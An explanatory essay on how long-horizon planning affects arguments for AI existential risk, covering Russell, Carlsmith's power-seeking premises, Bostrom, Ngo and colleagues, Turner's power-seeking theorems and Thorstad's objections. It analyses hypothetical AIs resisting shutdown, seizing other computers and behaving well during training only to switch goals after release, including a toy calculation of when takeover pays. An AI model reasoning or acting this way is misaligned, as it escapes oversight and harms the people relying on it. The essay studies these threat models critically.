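# Long-Horizon Planning in Arguments for AI Catastrophe: What the Evidence Should Change

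## What long-horizon planning is and why it was listed as missing from AI

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for their effects many steps later, and revising the plan as events unfold. People do it when they save for a house, run a firm or arrange a trip abroad. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a system that can work towards a distant result for months or years and overcome setbacks and human resistance. For most of the history of AI, machines planned well only in games and other narrow settings. They have since improved, which raises the question of how much more worried people should be if AI gets better at long plans, and how much sooner they should expect trouble.

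The worry is about existential catastrophe, which philosophers define as an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have held. In the second case, people could survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems they had built.

### Agents, goals and plans

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines an agent in *If We Succeed* (2022) as an entity that perceives and acts. He counts robots, people, corporations, nations and thermostats as agents. A goal is the result that an agent's actions aim at. A plan is a course of action that an agent picks because it expects the whole course to lead to the goal. A thermostat has a goal, a certain room temperature, but no plan, because it only reacts to the current reading.

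Outside of games, the outcome of a plan is uncertain. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a traveller whose flight from Paris to Rome leaves at 2:15 p.m. from an airport forty-five minutes away. Leaving home at 11:30 should be enough, but the taxi may break down or the drivers may strike. Leaving a day early would make missing the flight much less likely, but would mean a night in the departure lounge. The traveller has to weigh the certainty of catching the flight against the inconvenience of leaving early, and change the plan if the taxi never comes.

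Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximizes the expected total of future rewards. This total usually gives later rewards less weight. It adds the first reward, γ times the second, γ² times the third, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ at 0.99, the hundredth reward has about 37 percent of the first reward's weight. With γ at 0.9, it has about 0.003 percent, so it has almost no effect on training.

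### Why people plan in layers

A traveller planning the trip first decides whether to go, then whether to fly or drive, then how to reach the airport. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, break a similar trip down further, to dialling each digit of the taxi firm's number and contracting the muscles that lift the receiver. People don't think about those muscles when deciding whether to travel.

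A computer cannot plan a trip by checking every possible sequence of small steps, because there are too many. A trip of only 100 steps, with 10 possible actions at each, would have 10^100 sequences. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 10^82 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Real trips take far more than 100 steps. In the lecture slides *Life*, Russell (2012) multiplied 640 muscles by ten commands a second over a hundred years and estimated that a human life involves 20 trillion actions, and that attending one conference takes about 3 billion.

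Now suppose the traveller groups the 100 steps into ten stages of ten steps each, and can choose from ten familiar large actions at every stage, such as "take a taxi to the airport". That gives 10^10 outline plans. Filling in the small steps of one stage means searching another 10^10 sequences, so filling in all ten stages of the chosen outline means searching 10^11. The total is about 110 billion possibilities, which is a lot of work for a computer but not impossible. If the traveller already knows how to take a taxi, that stage needs no search.

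The saving depends on being able to work out each stage separately. If the choice of taxi affects which flight the traveller can catch, an outline that looks sound may turn out to have no workable details. Planning researchers call the guarantee that this never happens the downward refinement property. It means that every large-scale plan that appears to succeed can be filled in with small steps that really do. Russell notes that Bacchus and Yang called it naive in 1991 to expect the property to hold in general. Under a 2007 theorem, it always holds if the descriptions of what each large action achieves are true. The difficulty is then in writing true descriptions, because one like "A taxi gets me to the airport by noon" is true on most days but not all.

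People can plan with rough descriptions because they leave the distant future vague. While writing the book, Russell had exact plans for the next few words he would type, looser ones for lunch and that day's football final, and still looser ones for a move back to Berkeley in August. He filled in the details as each date approached.

### Russell's list of missing breakthroughs

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on AI and the problem of controlling it, Russell lists four conceptual breakthroughs that were still needed for human-level AI. Machines had to understand language with common sense and learn cumulatively, building new concepts and theories on old ones as science does. They also had to discover high-level actions for themselves and manage their own mental activity, using computation on the thoughts most likely to improve a decision.

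Russell called the discovery of actions the most important step. He ranked it first again in a getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, where it appears as reasoning and planning over long time scales. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but Russell pointed out that driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions.

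Existing algorithms could already build complex plans and carry them out if they were given a hierarchy of actions and a description of how each large action breaks down into smaller ones. Nobody had a method for constructing the hierarchy itself. Russell's example is a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. An engineer can train it to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the engineer has supplied the idea of standing. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful because it lets the robot walk, shake hands and see over walls. He also wanted it to find useful actions that have no name in any human language.

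If AI gains long-horizon planning, one reason to expect delay disappears and part of the danger is in place. Russell was "fairly confident" that humanity had some breathing space because several breakthroughs remained, and long-horizon planning was one of them. Machines with this ability could also look further into the future than people can. In a conflict, Russell wrote, they would anticipate and block human moves, as happened to the champions Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go. In 2022 Russell still listed decision-making over long timescales as missing, and thought it overly optimistic to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough.

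Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, disagreed with Russell. Shah could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell described, and took this to be the unstated belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. They disagree about whether somebody has to invent a way of building hierarchies of action, or whether a large enough learning system will learn the hierarchy it needs during training. Forecasters who count missing breakthroughs implicitly take a position on this question.

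### The expected remedy

Reinforcement learning researchers had a candidate long before 2019. Sutton and colleagues proposed to extend the idea of an action to what they called an option, a course of action that runs over several time steps. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which picks the small actions while the option runs;
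- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For the option "open the door", the initiation set contains the states in which there is a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A single small action counts as an option that lasts one step. This lets an agent use the same mathematics to choose between "twitch this muscle" and "travel to the city", and the usual learning and planning methods still apply.

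Options shorten the chain of steps a planner has to consider. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, known as hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that an agent predicting the future in large jumps makes fewer predictions over the same stretch of time, so its errors accumulate less. Options also make it easier to learn from failure, just as a researcher whose experiment went wrong does better to review a few decisions, such as how to prepare the data, than every keystroke. An agent can also drop an option midway, and Sutton and colleagues showed that doing so when a better one comes up can improve on the original plan.

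Options also have drawbacks. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot a great deal of learning, but it doesn't help with a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. A badly chosen set of options can slow learning down. Sutton and colleagues offered a way to improve options by giving them subgoals, but an agent that starts from nothing must use computation and experience to find useful ones, and those options may never save as much as it took to find them. More than a quarter of a century after the 1999 paper, Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still not clear what counts as good structure, or on which problems finding it helps.

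### How language models came to plan

Most of the AI agents that now carry out long tasks were built differently. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous amount of human writing. By itself, it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it in a loop. A program gives the model a task, and the model writes a command, perhaps a web search or a few lines of code. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

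When a user asks such an agent to arrange a trip, it can start by writing a plan in ordinary words, such as "check the visa rules, compare flights, find a hotel near the venue." The plan stays in the text that the model reads before each step, so it guides later steps, and the model can revise it if a flight sells out. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, on long jobs the agent keeps notes in a file, such as the budget and the bookings made so far, and rereads them when needed. It can also give the hotel search to a second agent, which visits a hundred web pages and returns three lines of text. The first agent can treat the whole search as one step, much as a planner treats an option, except that the search is specified by a written request instead of a formal definition.

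Developers also train models directly on long tasks, without having to specify the subtasks in advance. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the final result (for example, by whether software passes its tests), and reinforcement learning makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Russell's account of human planning helps explain how this could work while the discovery problem remained open. According to *Human Compatible*, people inherit most of their high-level actions through language and custom. "Buying a plane ticket" is now a single action, but in 1910 a would-be passenger faced a long and unpredictable process of research, letters and negotiation with aviation pioneers. A model that learns from human writing gets these high-level actions ready-made, along with plenty of advice on how to break each one into parts. Robots can use this knowledge too.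 Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses a language model to plan over meaningful skills, so it doesn't have to search through sequences of motor commands.

On this item, events have matched Shah's view more closely than Russell's. Agents that plan in layers arrived even though researchers still have no agreed method for discovering actions from scratch. But reusing actions that people have already named is easier than finding useful new ones, which is Russell's harder test, and fluent planning in words does not settle whether agents can pass it.

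Some AI developers kept planning on the list of missing abilities for longer. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the technology newsletter Big Technology that general human-level AI might take one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named better long-term reasoning and planning among the candidates. At a summit in New Delhi early in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*, Hassabis said that models could handle short-term reasoning but struggled to plan strategically over extended periods. Newer models have come out since, so measurements are needed to tell how large the gap is now.

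### Three meanings of a long horizon

Remarks like these can refer to quite different properties of a system, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others.

An AI's *task time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If an assistant succeeds half the time at arranging trips that would take an experienced travel agent four hours, its time horizon for that work is four hours, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

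*Execution coherence* is how steadily a system carries out a plan it has chosen, without dropping or undermining it. An assistant that decides on a cheap trip and then, eighty steps later, spends the whole budget on a hotel suite has poor execution coherence, even if the plan was good.

*Goal time horizon* is how far into the future a system's goals extend. One assistant may aim only for a confirmed booking this afternoon, while another chooses today's flights to keep the customer for ten years. The two could be equally good at booking flights. A long task doesn't require a long goal time horizon either, since a builder can spend two years on a house without caring what happens to it after the sale.

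## Finding the steps of the argument that depend on long-horizon planning

A system's task time horizon, its execution coherence and its goal time horizon matter at different points in the argument that AI could disempower humanity. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided that argument into six premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined the claim that by 2070:

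1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
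5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true. Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5 percent in 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later.

The systems in the first premise have three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve an objective, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it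 off, and would use the answer in its plans.

### What counts as agentic planning

Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo also counts, because it uses a model of the game to predict which moves lead towards a win and picks those. It isn't strategically aware, since its model of the world covers only the Go board. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't count.

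A language model that only writes an excellent business plan does not qualify either. To qualify, it would have to choose its words for their effects, for instance because it predicted that the reader would follow the plan and make money. An agent that writes a plan and then carries it out, as today's language model agents do, comes much closer.

Carlsmith sets no conditions on a system's internal workings, as long as people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. Some cases are still hard to classify. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over a long game, but Carlsmith could not tell whether it acts on anything like a picture of the long-term consequences. People might have expected such play to require high-level planning, but Carlsmith warns that guesses about what an AI will need for a task, based on how humans do it, have a poor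 record.

### Long-term goals are not part of the definition

Carlsmith explicitly does not assume in these definitions that a system's objectives are long-term, simple or constant, or that its planning is open-ended. A system can qualify if it plans only when somebody gives it a task, or if it plans towards a single action. AlphaGo counts, even though it has no objective beyond the end of the game.

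Some popular versions of the argument do start from long-term goals. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours draws heavily on Carlsmith's report, but the first claim in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* is that humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. 80,000 Hours argues that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks, that longer tasks need longer plans, and that "in this sense" the systems will have long-term goals. It uses "goal" to mean only that a system models outcomes, works out how to reach them and takes steps to get there.

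The inference is reasonable when goals are defined so thinly. A system that plans and completes a three-month software project has had a three-month goal. But 80,000 Hours then considers an AI that wants to exploit the source of its rewards indefinitely. The growth in task length does not show that any system has a goal like that, so a reader who accepts the first claim because of the software tasks still needs a separate reason to accept the later one.

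### Where the length of the horizon comes in

The ability to finish long tasks bears mainly on whether people can build the systems Carlsmith describes and whether they will want to. Much of the work that brings power, such as running a company or a research programme, takes months or years. A firm might not need a single long-term planner for this work. In an example of Carlsmith's, one program proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, another judges whether they are legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into subtasks. No single program plans to maximise the firm's earnings, but the combination does, so it counts as an agentic planner. People could do some of the steps, such as the legal review, which would be a useful check, but competition would push firms to replace them with something faster.

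The time horizon of a system's goals matters for a different reason. Carlsmith's case for expecting unintended power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with so many different goals that many agents will seek it. Suppose an AI runs the electricity grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. Carlsmith points out that this could do serious harm without threatening humanity's future. The danger would be much greater if the system broke into other computers to plan the supply better, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from control of the grid.

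Whether such steps are worth taking depends partly on how far ahead the system's goal extends. Extra computers are useful for a few hours if the goal concerns only tonight's storm. A system with the goal of maintaining the town's supply for the next twenty years could use whatever it gains throughout that time, and would have a strong reason not to let anyone replace it.

In a passage on myopia, or short-sightedness, as a possible safety measure, Carlsmith argues that the most typical dangerous systems have long-term objectives. Such systems have more time to gain and use power that humans aren't offering. They also have more reason to accept a disadvantage now for a later gain, for example by behaving well until their developers release them. A short-sighted system has less reason to seek power or to wait for a later gain. It is also more likely to give up power once it has finished using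 it, which matters because the fifth premise is about a permanent loss.

Short-sightedness would not always make a system safe. An extremely capable AI might do a lot of harm in a short time, and as AI gets faster, its time horizon would have to be shorter to be safe. Carlsmith also considers an AI that stops and starts its own internal clock. Relying on short-sightedness would also be difficult in practice, because people have long-term objectives and will want AI to pursue them, and because training on tasks with many steps may produce far-sighted systems whether or not anyone intends it. But short-sightedness is a fairly crude property, so developers may find it easier to instil and check than a full set of good values.

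### Seven conditions for seeking power

In 2025 Carlsmith returned to the argument in an essay series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, and conceded that some earlier work had been too vague about instrumental convergence. An AI may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to. The series therefore lists seven conditions that must hold before an AI goes rogue, Carlsmith's term for deliberately seeking power in ways its designers did not intend. Four concern the AI's agency, two its motivation and one its incentives.

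The list lets us ask what better performance on long tasks would show about each condition. Such performance is direct evidence if the tasks exercise the property in question, and indirect evidence if it makes the property more likely only given a further assumption.

| Condition | What has to be true of the AI | Evidence from better performance on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | It can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out | Direct |
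| Behaviour driven by planning | Its actions in the case at hand come from such a plan | Indirect |
| Execution coherence | It keeps to the plan instead of dropping or undermining it | Direct, up to the length tested |
| Awareness of the options | It understands how it could gain power, and considers plans for doing so | Indirect and weak |
| Concern for consequences | It cares at least a little about bringing about some result in the world | Indirect |
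| Adequate time horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it | None by itself |
| Incentives that favour seizing power | Going rogue looks better to it, overall, than its best alternative | None about its motives, indirect about its chance of success |

An agent that completes a week's worth of expert work on an unfamiliar software project has to find a workable plan and change it when something breaks. Carlsmith judges whether a system plans by whether describing it as planning helps predict its behaviour, so this is about as direct as evidence of planning ability gets. Success on a familiar project is weaker evidence, because the agent may be repeating a routine from its training.

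**Behaviour driven by planning.** People can plan, but they pull a hand off a hot stove without planning to. Similarly, a language model may plan well when asked to, but answer most requests without weighing the consequences of its words. Success on a long task suggests that a plan guided the agent during that task. The condition must hold when the agent could gain power, and the agent might not be acting from a plan at that point.

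**Execution coherence.** An agent has to stick with a long task to finish it, so success is good evidence of coherence. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can stick to its plan and still fail for lack of skill. Carlsmith requires that the AI not drop its plan for other priorities. Most test tasks don't check for this, because a coding job seldom sets an AI's priorities against each other. A plan to seize power might require months of lying from a system trained to be honest. Many people meet their deadlines at work but resolve to go to the gym every day and don't, which is Carlsmith's example of poor coherence.

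**Awareness of the options.** A system could repair software for a month without any idea of how a government would respond to a threat. Forecasters would learn more from tasks that involve negotiating with people or getting round opponents. Even a system with the necessary knowledge might never consider seizing power, and Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons for this. The system might be like most employees, who never think of embezzling from their company and would reject the idea if they did. Or it might be like a burglar without a conscience who overlooks an easy target by mistake. People would have good reason to worry if their safety depended on an AI much cleverer than them repeatedly making the burglar's mistake.

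**Concern for consequences.** An agent that keeps revising its code until the program works is steering towards a result. This nearly meets Carlsmith's condition, which covers results the AI wants either for their own sake or as a means to something else. It is much harder to tell which result the agent is after, such as a working program, a high score or the user's approval. These goals might give it quite different reasons to seek power.

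By 2025 Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents could, at least weakly, make plans, act on them, carry them out coherently and care about consequences. Companies want all four in an AI employee. It was harder to assess whether the agents were aware of the options and had a long enough time horizon.

### Why the time horizon needs separate evidence

An adequate time horizon depends on how fast an AI can gain power and use it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into many other computers might help in principle, but the AI wouldn't have time to do it. For the rest of the series, Carlsmith has in mind AI systems that pursue objectives over more than about a month.

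A task time horizon of a month does not meet that standard, because an AI might do a month of expert work in an afternoon. To do that work well, the AI needs to care about how things stand at the end of the afternoon. But a faster AI also needs less time to gain power, so a shorter goal time horizon may be enough to make power worth having.

Carlsmith expects some demand for AI that looks further ahead, such as for helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. But many other jobs are short, and there is no strong commercial case for an AI whose goals have no time limit. A system might also acquire a distant goal by accident, as when developers train it to be harmless and it ends up trying to minimise harm even in the far future. It is disputed whether training on long tasks tends to give a system longer-term goals, and better scores on those tasks do not settle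 the question.

An earlier version of the list, Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), calls this step a weak point in the classic arguments. Those arguments often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the reachable universe. An AI built to make money over the next year needs to care about that year, and we would need a further argument to show that it would care about the rest of time.

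### Incentives to seize power

An AI that meets all the other conditions may still prefer to do its job. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

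Better planning could improve her odds, but it wouldn't make her like her job any less or make her more willing to steal. The same is true of an AI, so performance on long tasks is evidence about only one part of the decision. Carlsmith thinks AI developers are on course to produce systems that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or come close, but finds the case for this last condition much less clear.

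The classic arguments avoid the difficulty by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, it could pick another. Even a slight preference for being in charge might then be enough to motivate a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives an example that shows how much depends on this assumption. Someone wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them make extra sure of the paperclip, but they would probably stay at home because the takeover would require a month away doing hacking and construction work.

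### How Bostrom and Ngo build in a long horizon

Much of this literature builds on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who explicitly includes the time horizon of an AI's goal in his argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why an AI would try to preserve itself, starting from the assumption that it has a final goal that "extends some way into the future". If the AI still exists later, it can help achieve its present goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. This argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal ends today.

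According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the book names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is strategizing, which means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. A skill counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In the book's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and then acts openly.

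An AI in Bostrom's story doesn't need all six superpowers at the start. One that is very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself the others. Poor long-range planning in today's systems is therefore less reassuring if the same systems are good at improving AI, because they could acquire the ability later with much less human help than it would otherwise take.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) are concerned with "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. This is a wider idea than a long time horizon, and a goal can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another. For example, an AI that tried to win every customer in the world by Friday would have a very large goal and a short horizon.

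Ngo and colleagues' argument still depends in large part on how long a system's goals last. They borrow Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is dead. Survival is useful to this robot only until the coffee arrives, so they concentrate on systems with broader goals, whose reasons to seek power would last longer. They expect such goals to come mostly from generalisation. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for instance, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A system that learned to pursue a goal on short tasks might likewise pursue it on much longer ones.

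Ngo and colleagues also describe how a long horizon could help a bad goal survive training. For example, developers might reward a travel assistant for booking the cheapest suitable flight, when it has somehow acquired the goal of sending passengers to one particular airline. If the assistant considers only the current booking, it chooses that airline, scores badly, and training changes it. If it looks further ahead and understands that it is in training, it books the cheapest flight throughout training. Its good scores then create no pressure to change its goal, the developers come to trust it, and it can switch to that airline after release.

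The two assistants have the same bad goal, but training corrects only the short-sighted one. Good behaviour during training is therefore weaker evidence of good goals in a system that can plan beyond the end of training. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) taught language models to behave well in training and badly once the date showed that they were in use. In the largest models, this behaviour often persisted through further safety training. The experiment shows that training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that a model with distant goals would develop it without being taught.

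## Calculating when a longer horizon makes power worth seeking

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot, as Clark recounts in *The Veto Variable* (2026). Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and grab resources regardless of the danger to anyone else. It will do these things even if nobody programs it to, because they help it win.

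Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* lists five things that would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of final goals: staying alive, keeping its goals unchanged, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

But a game of chess lasts only a few hours, and breaking into other machines takes time and may fail. Whether the robot should try depends on how long its goal lasts, how much the machines would help and how likely it is to get them.

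### A choice between working and gathering power

Suppose an AI screens chemicals for new drugs and finishes one batch a day. Its only goal is to finish as many batches as possible in the next H days, so H is its goal time horizon. If it works the whole time, it finishes H batches. It could instead spend the first k days trying to take over other people's computers. With probability p it succeeds, and then finishes m batches a day for the remaining H − k days. If it fails, its developers shut it down and it finishes nothing.

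The second course yields pm(H − k) batches on average, where pm is p times m. It beats ordinary work when

pm(H − k) > H.

If pm is greater than 1, this is true whenever H is longer than

pmk / (pm − 1).

If pm is 1 or less, gathering never wins. The AI would lose k days and could expect to work no faster afterwards.

| Days spent gathering (k) | Batches a day after success (m) | Chance of success (p) | Gathering wins if the horizon exceeds |
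|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 90 days |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 37.5 days |
| 30 | 10 | 0.1 | No horizon is long enough |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 days |

In the first row, an AI with a 60-day horizon would finish 60 batches by working and expect only 45 from gathering. With a one-year horizon, it would expect about 502 from gathering, compared with 365 from working.

A long horizon is therefore not enough to make power worth seeking. The AI in the third row would do better to work even if it cared about the next thousand years. The horizon an AI needs also shrinks as it gets faster at gaining power. The AI in the last row differs from the one in the first only in taking one day instead of thirty to gain power, and it needs a horizon of three days instead of ninety. Better planning could shorten k or raise p, so it could make power worth seeking even if the AI's goal extended no further into the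 future than before.

The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the AI in the third row could go back to work at one batch a day, its expected output after the attempt would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 batches a day, and gathering would produce more at any horizon longer than about 63 days. The attempt lowers expected output in the table only because the developers catch the AI and shut it down.

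### When later results count for less

A goal might fade with distance instead of stopping on a fixed day. Let g be the discount factor, as in reinforcement learning, so that each day's output counts g times as much as the day before's. An AI that works forever at one batch a day then gets a total value of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). One that gathers first gets nothing for k days and then an average of pm a day, worth pm·g^k/(1 − g) in total. Gathering wins if

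pm·g^k > 1.

For the first row of the table, g must exceed about 0.9866, which gives an effective horizon of about 75 days. Researchers often use this term for 1/(1 − g), because an endless stream of discounted output is worth as much as that many days of output at full value.

For the second row, g only has to exceed about 0.948, an effective horizon of 19 days, which is shorter than the 30 days the AI would spend gathering. Gathering can still be worthwhile because discounting never reduces the weight of later days to zero, and at this value of g a fifth of the total weight lies beyond day 30. Developers who give an AI an effective horizon of three weeks therefore cannot rule out that it would favor a plan that takes a month.

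### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The drug-screening model assumes that more computers would help the AI. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about goals in general. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They assume the agent always follows the best possible policy for its reward function and discount factor, γ.

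They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V is the largest total discounted reward the agent could get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

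In a smaller version of their example, a robot can press a switch that puts it in a shutdown state forever. Otherwise, it enters a corridor and must go on to room A or room B, where it stays. The reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state with an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. From the corridor, the robot can choose the better of two rooms. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3.

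The discount factor γ determines how much this advantage matters. If γ is 0, the robot compares only the next two states, shutdown and the corridor, and half of all reward functions favour each. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering, so the robot compares shutdown with the better room, and two-thirds of reward functions favour staying on. For values in between, the share that favour staying on is 1/2 + γ/6. With nine rooms instead of two, that share would approach nine-tenths as γ approaches 1.

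Turner and colleagues can say what "most reward functions" favour without assuming that rewards are random. They take any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each action. Suppose the shutdown state and the two rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and a far-sighted robot would stay on in the other four. They prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, and could settle permanently in some other state, the versions favouring shutdown can equal but never outnumber those favouring staying on. For shorter horizons, they have proofs only for cases where one choice offers a matching copy of everything the other offers.

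They also conjecture, but have not proved, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power from others. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds that the agent can fully observe.

In a post on the website TurnTrout, Turner later called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment and recommended a follow-up paper instead. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the results to agents that choose less than perfectly, since trained agents may be far from optimal. According to Clark, work by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) also moved closer to real training. They argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in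 a new situation.

### Thorstad's objection

Even if power is useful for most goals, agents may not go to catastrophic lengths to get it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

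The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its supporters often defend only the first. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

We can add scruples like these to the drug-screening model. Suppose the AI in the first row dislikes taking over other people's computers as much as it would dislike losing 100 batches. The takeover is still worthwhile over a long enough horizon, but the horizon needed rises from 90 days to 290. Suppose instead that the AI dislikes each day people are without their computers as much as losing one batch. A successful takeover is then worth two batches a day to it rather than three. Because the takeover has a one-half chance of success, the AI can expect only one batch a day from trying, and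 no horizon is long enough to make it worthwhile.

Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for an AI that cares about harm for as long as the harm lasts, which would be forever if humanity lost power permanently. But the objection holds only if this concern is large enough relative to what the AI stands to gain. If a successful takeover brought ten batches a day, the same concern would reduce the daily gain only to nine, and the takeover would be worth attempting at any horizon beyond about 39 days.

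Thorstad accepts that AI will be misaligned to some degree, since even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count. He argues that existing examples are far less severe than the third claim requires, where an AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values another goal enough to outweigh it. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a scenario based on one in Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an AI gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. The model rejected the idea and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the problem, but an AI that meant to seize power would have reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that such a system would hide its plans.

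His first criticism of the theorems is that an agent may want to avoid shutdown and keep its options open without wanting to disempower humanity. He also questions what counting reward functions can show. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine such states and the world outside offers only two rooms, a far-sighted agent with random rewards will choose Dreamland nine times out of eleven. If we trust the counting, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. If we reply that a clever agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, we can't infer much from the modeller's choice to represent shutdown as a single state.

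Thorstad also denies that swapping rewards shows which goals an AI is likely to have. A person who wants to help an old lady across the street isn't just lucky to lack the swapped preference for robbing her, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's goals at random either. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), adds that a theorem which ignores the designers' choices shows at most that they should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues had already granted that designers try to choose good reward functions, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is right that the theorems can't settle this, because it depends on how training works.

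### What an AI with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks what follows. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

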